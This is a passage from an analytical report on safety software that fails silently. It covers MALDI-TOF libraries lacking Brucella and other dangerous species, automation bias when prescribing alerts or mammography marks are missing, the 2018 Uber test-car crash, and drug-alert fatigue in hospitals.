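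These figures don't show that the instrument caused the difference. Laboratories that own one may be larger and have more people in the room. In three of the four events, the Gram stain, a quick dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups, also gave the wrong group, which suggested more ordinary bacteria. Staff used a safety cabinet in three of the ten events, and each of those laboratories had isolated *Brucella* before. Experience with the organism may have protected workers more than any feature of the software did.

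### What a warning could have prevented

All eight Canadian incidents arose while staff were preparing samples on an open bench. A worker has to open the culture and pick a colony before the instrument can identify it, so that person and others nearby may already have breathed in the bacteria before a result appears. A message saying "this library does not contain *Brucella*" would have come too late to protect the staff in these incidents.

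*Safely Implementing New Diagnostics Platforms Commonly Used in Clinical Laboratories* (Egan and Perry, 2023) describes two recent cases in which laboratories made a correct preliminary identification of *B. pseudomallei* but had worked outside a safety cabinet. Thirteen people were exposed in one laboratory and 10 in the other. Since exposures happen even when the identification is right, it would be wrong to blame all of the Canadian and New York exposures on the missing spectra.

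A warning could still have changed what people did next. *Three recent laboratory-associated Brucella incidents resulting in >70 exposures, New York City* (Ackelsberg, Rakeman and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2015 case in which a laboratory opened a patient's blood cultures in a safety cabinet and saw small Gram-negative bacteria, which is how *Brucella* looks. Staff then worked with the bacteria on an open bench for a week, until an outside laboratory identified them as probable *Brucella*. The account includes no MALDI-TOF result, but it shows how much handling can follow the first sign of *Brucella*.

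An unexplained "no identification" can lead a worker to handle the culture more. Bruker's manual recommends responding to this result by trying a different preparation method or a different type of test. That is sensible if the first sample was badly prepared, but if the colony is *Brucella*, the worker prepares a dangerous organism a second time. An explicit notice that the library lacks *Brucella* would give the worker a reason to move the culture into a safety cabinet first. This seems to be the strongest argument against silence here, although no study has counted how many exposures came from repeat preparations.

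Warnings can also protect people in other laboratories. Two of the Canadian incidents occurred in organisations that had no MALDI-TOF instrument. They had received specimens for confirmation after another laboratory's instrument had misidentified the bacterium or failed to identify it. The first laboratory had its result before the second opened the specimen, so a warning attached to that result could have been sent with the sample.

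### A blank result and a wrong name

Six of the Canadian incidents happened in five organisations that owned an instrument, and these organisations wrote stricter procedures after each one. The trigger they chose for extra precautions was a result of "no identification" in two cases, slow growth combined with small Gram-negative bacteria in two, the region the specimen came from in one, and the type of specimen in one. Staff can respond to a blank result because they can see it, but a confident wrong name looks like a correct one, so it can prompt extra care only if someone has already listed the names the instrument might mistakenly give to a dangerous species.

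Antonation, Tracz and colleagues (2020) studied how well Bruker's instruments recognise security-sensitive species. They report that the anthrax bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, can be identified as its relative *Bacillus cereus* with a score above 2.0. This result doesn't look suspicious, so exposure can continue until further tests reveal the mistake. By contrast, they expect *Brucella* to produce no identification because it has no near neighbours in the library, though the reports of *Ochrobactrum* show exceptions. In the South Korean case, "no identification" and "*Ochrobactrum*" are compatible descriptions, because a score of 1.411 counts as no identification but the software can still show the name of the best match. A laboratory that reads the name and ignores the score will take the wrong species as the answer, even though the system abstained.

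Egan and Perry describe a traveller from Mexico whose bacteria reached New York State's public health laboratory from two hospitals in 2016. One hospital had labelled its sample *Haemophilus influenzae*, a common bacterium, and the other had labelled its sample an unknown Gram-negative organism. Staff grew fresh cultures of the first sample on the open bench. The "unknown" label led them to be more cautious with the second, and they did its initial tests in a safety cabinet. Those tests did not point to *Brucella*, so staff then prepared that sample for MALDI-TOF on the open bench as well. The instrument identified *Brucella*, and they moved the sample to a high-containment laboratory.

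A result of "no identification" can also come after staff have already been exposed. In 2017 another New York laboratory tested a patient's bacteria on an open bench and got positive results for oxidase, urease and catalase, three enzymes that *Brucella* typically produces. It then prepared a MALDI-TOF sample, also on the open bench, and the instrument gave no identification. The laboratory was one large open room, and many technologists were exposed.

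### What the restricted libraries add

Antonation and colleagues at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory reanalysed four years of spectra from well-characterised strains to test how much of the missing capability a laboratory can recover with a better library. The standard Bruker library contained none of the security-sensitive species, so its sensitivity for those species was 0%. A negative result from it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does a negative result from the altered scanning tool.

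With Bruker's restricted library added, 52.8% of the results still failed to identify the species with a score above 2.0. The figure fell to 20.3% with the national laboratory's own library, though this also counts a separate check for a protein peak found in plague bacteria. The table gives each option's sensitivity and the negative likelihood ratio calculated from the published figures.

| Species | Sensitivity, Bruker with restricted library | Sensitivity, national library | Negative likelihood ratio, Bruker | Negative likelihood ratio, national |
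|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yersinia pestis* (plague) | 41.9% | 70.6% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| *Francisella tularensis* (tularaemia) | 32.2% | 77.5% | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax) | 86.3% | 90.4% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The ratios are only rough guides, because they measure how well the libraries separate each species from its close relatives, and the hundreds of results came from only 15 to 33 isolates of each dangerous species. Even so, a laboratory with the restricted library still cannot put much trust in a negative result for plague or tularaemia. If a notice disappeared once the library was installed, its absence would give false reassurance.

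The results are better if the aim is to protect workers rather than name the exact species. Many samples of *F. tularensis* scored between 1.7 and 2.0, enough to suggest the genus, and Antonation and colleagues advise treating any *Francisella* result as cause for immediate concern. For *Brucella*, Bruker's restricted library identified the correct genus 99.6% of the time. Its only *Brucella* species was *B. melitensis*, which probably explains why the species was misidentified in the South Korean case, but the genus is enough for lab workers to know to stop work on the open bench.

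### Warnings on the result and rules for the bench

Bruker attaches warnings to some species names. In its November 2023 release notes, the comment for *Burkholderia thailandensis* warns that it closely resembles the highly pathogenic *B. pseudomallei* and *B. mallei*, that these two may not be in the database, and that an experienced professional should choose another method to tell the species apart. Several *Clostridium* species have similar comments about *C. botulinum*, which causes botulism and is not in the library. According to the user manual, these comments appear beside the result and again in the report.

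These are targeted notices, and like any accurate targeted notice, they partly restore the missing capability. Bruker can warn a laboratory that it may have *B. pseudomallei* without giving it the restricted spectra, because a match to the harmless relative is a rough sign of the dangerous species. This works only if the library contains a relative similar enough to match. If nothing matches, there is no name to attach a comment to, and the user gets the ordinary red result.

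According to the notes, the anthrax warning may appear with related species such as *B. cereus*. Since *B. cereus* is common and anthrax is extremely rare, nearly every such warning will be a false alarm, and staff may learn to ignore it. Extending the warning to every "no identification" result would add relatively little burden, since at the 4.3% rate in Bruker's evaluation it would appear on 43 of every 1,000 samples.

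Egan and Perry recommend roughly that policy. They advise laboratories to treat both "no identification" and the name of a close relative as possible signs of a dangerous pathogen, and to keep such samples off the open bench. Ackelsberg and colleagues recommend starting precautions earlier. They advise laboratories to handle all slow-growing organisms in a cabinet and not to use MALDI-TOF until they have ruled out the dangerous agents.

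In CDC's 2023 webinar *Recognizing, Identifying and Reporting the Identification of Select Agents and Toxins*, the speaker on MALDI-TOF advised laboratories to check that their database includes the dangerous species and to treat every isolate as unknown until they have identified it. He also recommended doing a full extraction in a tube before putting the sample on the plate. In a study he described, full extraction killed all the bacteria tested, while two quicker methods left survivors. It takes 10 minutes, about five more than the faster method. A safety cabinet costs about one twenty-fifth as much as the instrument.

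Some laboratories now have rules that take effect before anyone picks a colony. *Brucella* grows slowly, and blood cultures usually need more than 48 hours to show it. *Laboratory Exposures from an Unsuspected Case of Human Infection with Brucella canis* describes a laboratory where 17 staff had high-risk exposures. The laboratory then began using a safety cabinet and extra protective equipment to open any aerobic blood culture that turned positive after 48 hours, and labelling the resulting plates as possibly dangerous. Such a rule works whatever the library contains. Egan and Perry describe a laboratory that had several exposures in 2016 and received another suspicious culture in 2017. In 2017, staff did all the work in a safety cabinet, stopped when they saw small Gram-negative bacteria under the microscope, and had no exposures.

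These rules depend on someone examining the bacteria before they go into the instrument, which is becoming less common. The CDC speaker said that most high-throughput laboratories, especially in big hospitals, now go straight to MALDI-TOF and have cut back on nearly everything else. He would prefer at least two tests that agree. In a laboratory that has dropped the Gram stain, the instrument's result may be the first sign that something is wrong, and staff who get an unexplained "no identification" are then more likely to prepare another sample on the open bench.

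## Prescribing, mammography and driving software that gave no warning

A laboratory worker who gets "no identification" has a result to respond to, but much safety software displays nothing when it finds no problem. A prescription goes through, or a scan comes back without a mark. If users take this as an all-clear, they check less carefully themselves. Several experiments have measured how much readers' detection falls as a result, and the findings suggest that the drop of 20 percentage points assumed in the example of the 10,000 scans was about right.

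### Drug alerts that did not appear

Prescribing software often checks each order and shows an alert if, for example, the drug interacts dangerously with another the patient takes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the alert is missing. In a simulated system, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia prescribed for nine fictional patients. For each patient, the students got a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was wrong for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference inside the software.

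Every student worked under three conditions. With correct alerts, the software flagged only the dangerous prescription. With incorrect alerts, it flagged a safe prescription instead of the dangerous one. In the third condition, the software gave no alerts, and the researchers told the students that it was not checking for errors and advised them to use the drug reference.

| Condition | Scenarios in which students missed the error |
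|---|---|
| Correct alert | 8.3% |
| No checking, and students knew it | 49.1% |
| Alert missing, and students did not know it | 77.8% |

Telling the students that the software was not checking is a form of explicit abstention. A missing alert looks the same to the user as a silent zero. Students missed 28.7 percentage points more errors when an alert was missing than when they were told the software was not checking.

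The figures also show how much harm comes from losing a capability and how much comes from hiding the loss. If a hospital removed this check and its doctors behaved like the students, misses would rise from 8.3% to 49.1% even with a clear announcement, because the alerts had been catching errors that people could not find alone. Without the announcement, misses would rise to 77.8%, so the announcement would prevent about two-fifths of the increase.

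The missing warning may not account for all 28.7 points. In the scenarios with a missing alert, the software also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, and a student who had just dealt with that alert may have thought the software had already found the patient's problem. A real tool that has lost one of its checks would still show its other alerts, so users could get the same impression. However, the experiment does not show how large the effect would be without the false alarm.

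The gap between failing to alert students and telling them that nothing was being checked was statistically significant in all three versions of the task. It was 33.3 points with short scenarios, 26.7 with long ones and 24.5 when an interruption forced students to stop and calculate a dose. Lyell and colleagues had expected complexity to make people rely on the software more, but found no such effect. They suspect that their long and short scenarios were too similar in difficulty, since without alerts, students missed nearly half the errors in both.

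The participants were inexperienced, and only 5.8% had previous training in electronic prescribing. They knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. Practising doctors might rely on the alerts less because they know the drugs better, or more because they are busier.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, so that the person reading it does not overlook them. In a British trial of one CAD tool, R2 ImageChecker, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the marks. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how often readers miss cancers that the computer has missed. The trial contained only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty of these had cancer,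 and the computer had missed 20 of the 30, either by leaving the images unmarked or by marking the wrong place.

Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the computer's marks. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, and did especially badly on the cancers that the computer had missed. The researchers had not expected this, and could not tell whether the missing marks had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They therefore gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers, who found significantly more of the cancers. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports that the readers with the computer's output detected 21% of the cancers that the computer missed, while the readers without it detected 46%.

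The cancers were hard to detect, since even unaided readers missed more than half. But difficulty can't explain the 25-point gap between the groups, because both saw the same images. Differences between the readers might explain some of it. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided ones, which probably would have helped the aided group rather than hurt it.

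This experiment is closer than the others to the removal of a capability. The aided readers had learned what to expect from the tool during the trial, when it correctly marked roughly 70% of the cancers. Nobody told them that it marked only 33% in the new set. Alberdi and colleagues tried to conceal the drop by matching the number of cases and the rate of false marks to the earlier sets, because readers who noticed it might have changed how they used the tool. A developer who silently removes a capability from a familiar product puts its users in much the same position.

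The researchers had also told the readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's output. If the readers had searched as thoroughly as usual and then used the marks only to add findings, a missing mark could not have made their readings worse. The instruction may have failed because people search less thoroughly when they know that a second check will follow, or because they notice something suspicious but dismiss it when they see that the computer has not marked it.

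Later experiments have found the same pattern. *The message matters*, a study of how CAD tools word their recommendations, reviews work in which people missed more cancers when the tool failed to highlight the cancer, or highlighted a different area, than when they had no tool. A mark in the wrong place may do a different kind of harm from a missing mark, because it draws attention away from the cancer.

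### Chest X-rays labelled "Normal"

When a film has no marks, the reader has to infer that the computer found nothing. Some newer tools display a verdict, which makes a false negative more explicit. Bernstein and colleagues studied this with radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

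The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers displayed "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image, read the verdict aloud and attributed it to an AI program. They had chosen the verdicts themselves, deliberately labelling four cancers "Normal" and eight healthy images "Abnormal". The three sessions differed in whether the radiologists believed the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box outlined the suspicious area on images labelled "Abnormal".

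Working alone, the radiologists failed to follow up the four mislabelled cancers 2.7% of the time. When shown the "Normal" label, they failed 20.7% to 33.0% of the time, depending on the session. Radiologists could readily see these cancers without help, so false negatives also affect cases that are not borderline.

Radiologists' miss rate was 33.0% when they thought the AI's negative verdict would stay on file and 26.7% when they thought it would be deleted, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). Their false-alarm rate fell significantly, from 86.0% to 80.5%, when they expected the verdict to be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record. If so, a silent zero that the software writes into a patient's file could be harder to overrule than one that appears briefly on a screen, but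 this experiment does not establish that.

The boxes seemed to help more. Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when boxes appeared on the abnormal images (*p* = 0.04), even though images labelled "Normal" looked the same in both sessions. The researchers attribute this to the boxes saving effort on the abnormal images, which left radiologists with more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

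The analysis of misses covers only four cancers and five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had not fully believed the cover story. Each session therefore had 20 readings, so one more miss would shift a rate by about five percentage points. The difference between having the AI and not having it is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but the differences between the sessions with AI are much less reliable. Some other recent work on automation bias does not address misses. For example, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there.

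The table compares the miss rates for problems that the aid failed to flag.

| Experiment | Missed with the aid | Missed without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, no drug alert | 77.8% | 49.1% | 28.7 points |
| Alberdi and colleagues, cancer not marked correctly | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| Bernstein and colleagues, "Normal", kept on file | 33.0% | 2.7% | 30.3 points |
| Bernstein and colleagues, "Normal", deleted | 26.7% | 2.7% | 24.0 points |
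| Bernstein and colleagues, "Normal", kept on file, boxes on abnormal images | 20.7% | 2.7% | 18.0 points |

In the example of the 10,000 scans, the break-even point was where one miss is as bad as 500 notices. These losses would move that figure to between about 330 and 560. However, unlike in ordinary practice, every prescribing scenario in the experiments contained an error and half the images in both radiology sets showed cancer. A screening reader may look at hundreds of healthy patients in a row.

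### Experience and skill

Experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

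| Readers | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did, but still accepted many of them. The figures cover wrong ratings in general and do not separate out cases in which the AI missed something.

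A reanalysis of the British mammography trial suggests the opposite. The original trial found no significant average effect of the computer's marks on how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that the marks had helped some decisions and hindered others. They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy cases recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. They then estimated how the marks changed the chance of a correct decision for each combination of skill and difficulty.

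The computer's marks raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) among the six most skilled. The computer had correctly marked most of the easier cancers, but an earlier analysis of the same trial found that it had missed most of the harder ones. Skilled readers may have been affected more because they could have found some of those cancers unaided, whereas a weaker reader who would have overlooked a faint cancer anyway is no worse off for trusting an unmarked film.

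Povyakalo and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis. They derived the dividing lines between skilled and less skilled readers, and between easy and hard cancers, from the same data, and six readers is a small group. If the finding is right, it contradicts the claim on the device's label that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" when readers use it as instructed. It would also mean that an overseer who compares only average results with and without a tool could conclude that the tool is harmless even though it makes the best readers worse.

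The two results can both be true because Dratsch and colleagues grouped people by experience, while Povyakalo and colleagues grouped them by measured performance. Neither result supports leaving out a notice on the grounds that the users are experts.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a more encouraging result. Two people, or an AI and then a person, read each mammogram in turn. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if it came from an AI instead of a human colleague, so readers can evidently be sceptical of AI. But the study compared wrong AI opinions with wrong human ones, so it doesn't show that a person given a wrong AI opinion does as well as one working alone. The AI also found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, so many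 of the errors that second readers corrected may have been false alarms and not misses. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's Volvo-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were deliberately disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Uber's software also suppressed hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

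The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not alert the operator when the suppression began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had completed three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations, and investigators ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

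Earlier in the same trip, the software had announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With the same reaction time, an alert at the start of the suppressed second would have come too late. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, so losing that braking probably mattered more than the lack of a message about it.

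### From failed aids to removed capabilities

The aid in the medical experiments sometimes made mistakes, whereas a removed capability fails every time. The user sees no warning in either case, so the immediate effect should be similar if the user expects the software to check.

The researchers had given people reasons to expect warnings. Lyell and colleagues showed the students a video of the alerts working correctly, and Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists that each AI program performed above a certain standard. Longtime users of a product have similar expectations when its developer removes a check in an update. New users have less reason to expect that check but may still assume it is there. Lyell and colleagues never told the students which kinds of error the software looked for, yet the students behaved as if no alert meant no error.

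A working tool tends to miss the same difficult cancers that people miss, which limits how much a reader loses by trusting it. After a removal, the tool misses the obvious ones as well. Readers may then miss them too, since radiologists missed almost none of Bernstein's four cancers on their own but up to a third when the screen showed "Normal".

Over time, users might notice more easily that software never flags a type of problem than that it occasionally misses one. A pharmacist who knows that a drug combination used to trigger an alert may realise that it no longer does. But this depends on users finding out about the problems they missed, and someone reading mammograms may not hear about a missed cancer until long afterwards, if at all.

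The gap is harder to notice when the rest of the tool works well. According to the NTSB's review of the research, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), test operators said they found it easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. After a developer removes one capability from a good product, the rest still works, and each correct result gives users another reason to trust a blank result.

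### Training and standing notices

A general warning did little for the medical students. Before they began, Lyell and colleagues told all of them that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference. The students still missed 77.8% of the errors that triggered no alert. The same students missed far fewer when they knew the software was not checking at all. A standing notice is therefore more likely to work if it lists what the software does not check than if it warns that the software can make mistakes.

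How strongly a warning is worded also matters. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people about the benefits or the drawbacks of CAD before they searched mammograms for cancer. This made no difference to their over-reliance on the tool in the first experiment. In the second, a stronger warning with more forceful instructions reduced over-reliance, and a third experiment found a similar result when cancers were rarer. The warnings concerned a tool that sometimes failed, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a notice that it never looks for a particular condition. They also don't show whether the effect would last through months of routine work.

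If a notice includes a number, it has to be the right one. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the tool's false-alarm rate into account when it flagged a mammogram, but ignored it when the tool found nothing. Ignoring it for negative results does little harm. For the intact scanning tool, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% would change the negative likelihood ratio only from 0.105 to 0.118. A notice that gives only the false-alarm rate would therefore barely help readers judge whether to trust a negative result.

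Lyell and colleagues cite earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by exposing users to failures, teaching them about the bias and prompting them to verify results, and conclude that these had little success. This is partly because some people look up the information that would reveal the mistake and still don't take it in. A notice that sends users to another source cannot prevent this, but it can remove the impression that the software has already checked.

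Uber gave its operators a good deal of training, including practice reacting to jaywalking pedestrians on a closed course, and banned phones in the car. It still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. According to Wired, one of them had designed the poster at the Tempe office that warned colleagues not to use their phones. Several months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting two people in each car. Two operators who lost their jobs over phone use told Wired that they would not have used their phones with a colleague beside them.

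When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it relied less on the operator's memory and self-discipline. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts operators when they look away from the road for several seconds. It also restored the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, which now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. To make this possible, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority.

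## Drug-safety alerts that clinicians override

Software can also warn too often. The medical students missed few errors when an alert flagged only the dangerous medicine. Hospital software raises many more alerts, mostly about risks that the prescriber is already managing or that hardly matter for the patient. Clinicians override about four in five of these alerts, which is the best evidence against putting a notice on every case that a removed capability might affect.

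### What clinicians do with the alerts

A typical alert system checks each new order against the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies, using a commercial database of drug interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When a clinician tried to sign a set of orders, a window opened and blocked further work until the clinician clicked "Override" to place the order or "Erase Order" to cancel it. All the alerts for one drug appeared together in the same font and colour. About a quarter of medication orders triggered at least one alert, and some triggered as many as 18.

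Clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7) in the newest pooled estimate, from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), covered more types of alert and found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

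Experts in the studies behind the 2020 review judged 29.4% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts, but 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts, which is too wide to show how many important warnings clinicians ignore.

Studies that examined the alerts found that few called for action. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Hospital pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* rated 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) as both correct and relevant to the patient. At the teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labeled "very severe", and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they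 reviewed. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts.

A reasonable override can still fail if the clinician doesn't follow through. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians were right to override just over two-thirds of interaction alerts, but they carried out the intended action in less than two-thirds of those cases.

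Override rates are a poor measure of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They argue that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert, so if clinicians wrongly dismiss one type in particular, the design of that alert may be at fault. They suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

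### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

Clinicians might ignore alerts because there are too many to sort through, or because they have learned that a particular kind is seldom useful. If the number of alerts is the problem, even an accurate and relevant abstention notice adds to it. If uninformative alerts are the problem, a developer can avoid most of the harm by showing only abstention notices that carry new information.

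*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. That rate had little room to fall, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

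For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). This supports the explanation that clinicians accept fewer reminders because they receive so many. General busyness doesn't seem to be the reason, because neither the number of patients nor the number of visits had a measurable effect.

The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the 30% drop held for a single clinician, going from three reminders to four would reduce the total accepted by about 7%, since 4 × 0.70 is 2.8. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the total would instead rise by about 9%.

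Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This is consistent with clinicians learning to disregard repeated alerts, but they may also have had the same good reason to override each time. Ancker and colleagues could not check each of the more than one million alerts for relevance, so they used repetition as a proxy for low information.

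Ancker and colleagues also tested whether new reminders lose their effect over time. Only one of six, a flu vaccination reminder, showed an early peak followed by a decline, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study they cite found that response rates to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

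These are all comparisons between clinicians with different patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Neither explanation predicts this, and it may reflect differences in their patients' illnesses. The evidence is stronger for removing repeated messages than for any exact limit on the number of messages.

### Switching alerts off and ranking them

In 2014 the Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept only the severe ones. The table covers orders that triggered a single alert in the five months before and after the change.

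| Type of alert | Shown before | Accepted before | Shown after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians accepted fewer than half as many of these alerts as before. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so clinicians may have paid no more attention to severe ones than before. They did not pay more attention to the other types of alert. The study did not measure harm to patients.

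The hospital created a silent zero for intermediate interactions when it removed these alerts. It announced the change by email, but its residents and fellows rotated between two hospitals, so some who arrived later may not have seen the message. Silence is easier to defend here than in most cases because clinicians had overridden about 98% of the interaction alerts.

A Japanese university hospital removed two types of alert, for "powerful drugs" and for prescriptions of seven or more drugs, which together had caused about 13,000 interruptions a month. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, found that the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, while prescribing of powerful drugs did not increase. They observed no patient harm, though a year of data from one hospital could easily miss rare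 harm. In their survey, 55% of physicians said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them, and 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a critical error.

The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, switched the units in random order to a system that showed only high-risk interactions. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after adjustment for differences between patients and units (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Only five units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effects of removing poor alerts in some units and introducing good ones in others. The trial's main outcome was how often staff gave these combinations rather than any resulting injuries.

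Hospitals can also keep the less important alerts but make them easier to ignore. One hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* used three alert levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The levels covered different kinds of problems, so the format can't explain the whole difference.

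Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran a randomised trial comparing two kinds of alert for neurology patients whom a statistical model had identified as at raised risk of a suicide attempt. In 289 visits, clinicians saw a pop-up and an icon in the patient summary. In 307 visits, they saw only the icon, which opened the same message when they moved the pointer over it. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits without it. The pop-up appeared in fewer than 4% of all clinic visits, and it might work less well if clinicians saw it much more often.

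Stronger interruptions can also cause harm. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an almost unavoidable block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received necessary treatment late, although Penn Medicine reported that none were harmed.

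It is hard to show that removing alerts changes harm when their benefit is uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce adverse interactions (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which reviewed medication software more broadly, found moderate evidence that improved or targeted systems reduce both errors and adverse drug events.

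### Watches and scanners that give no answer

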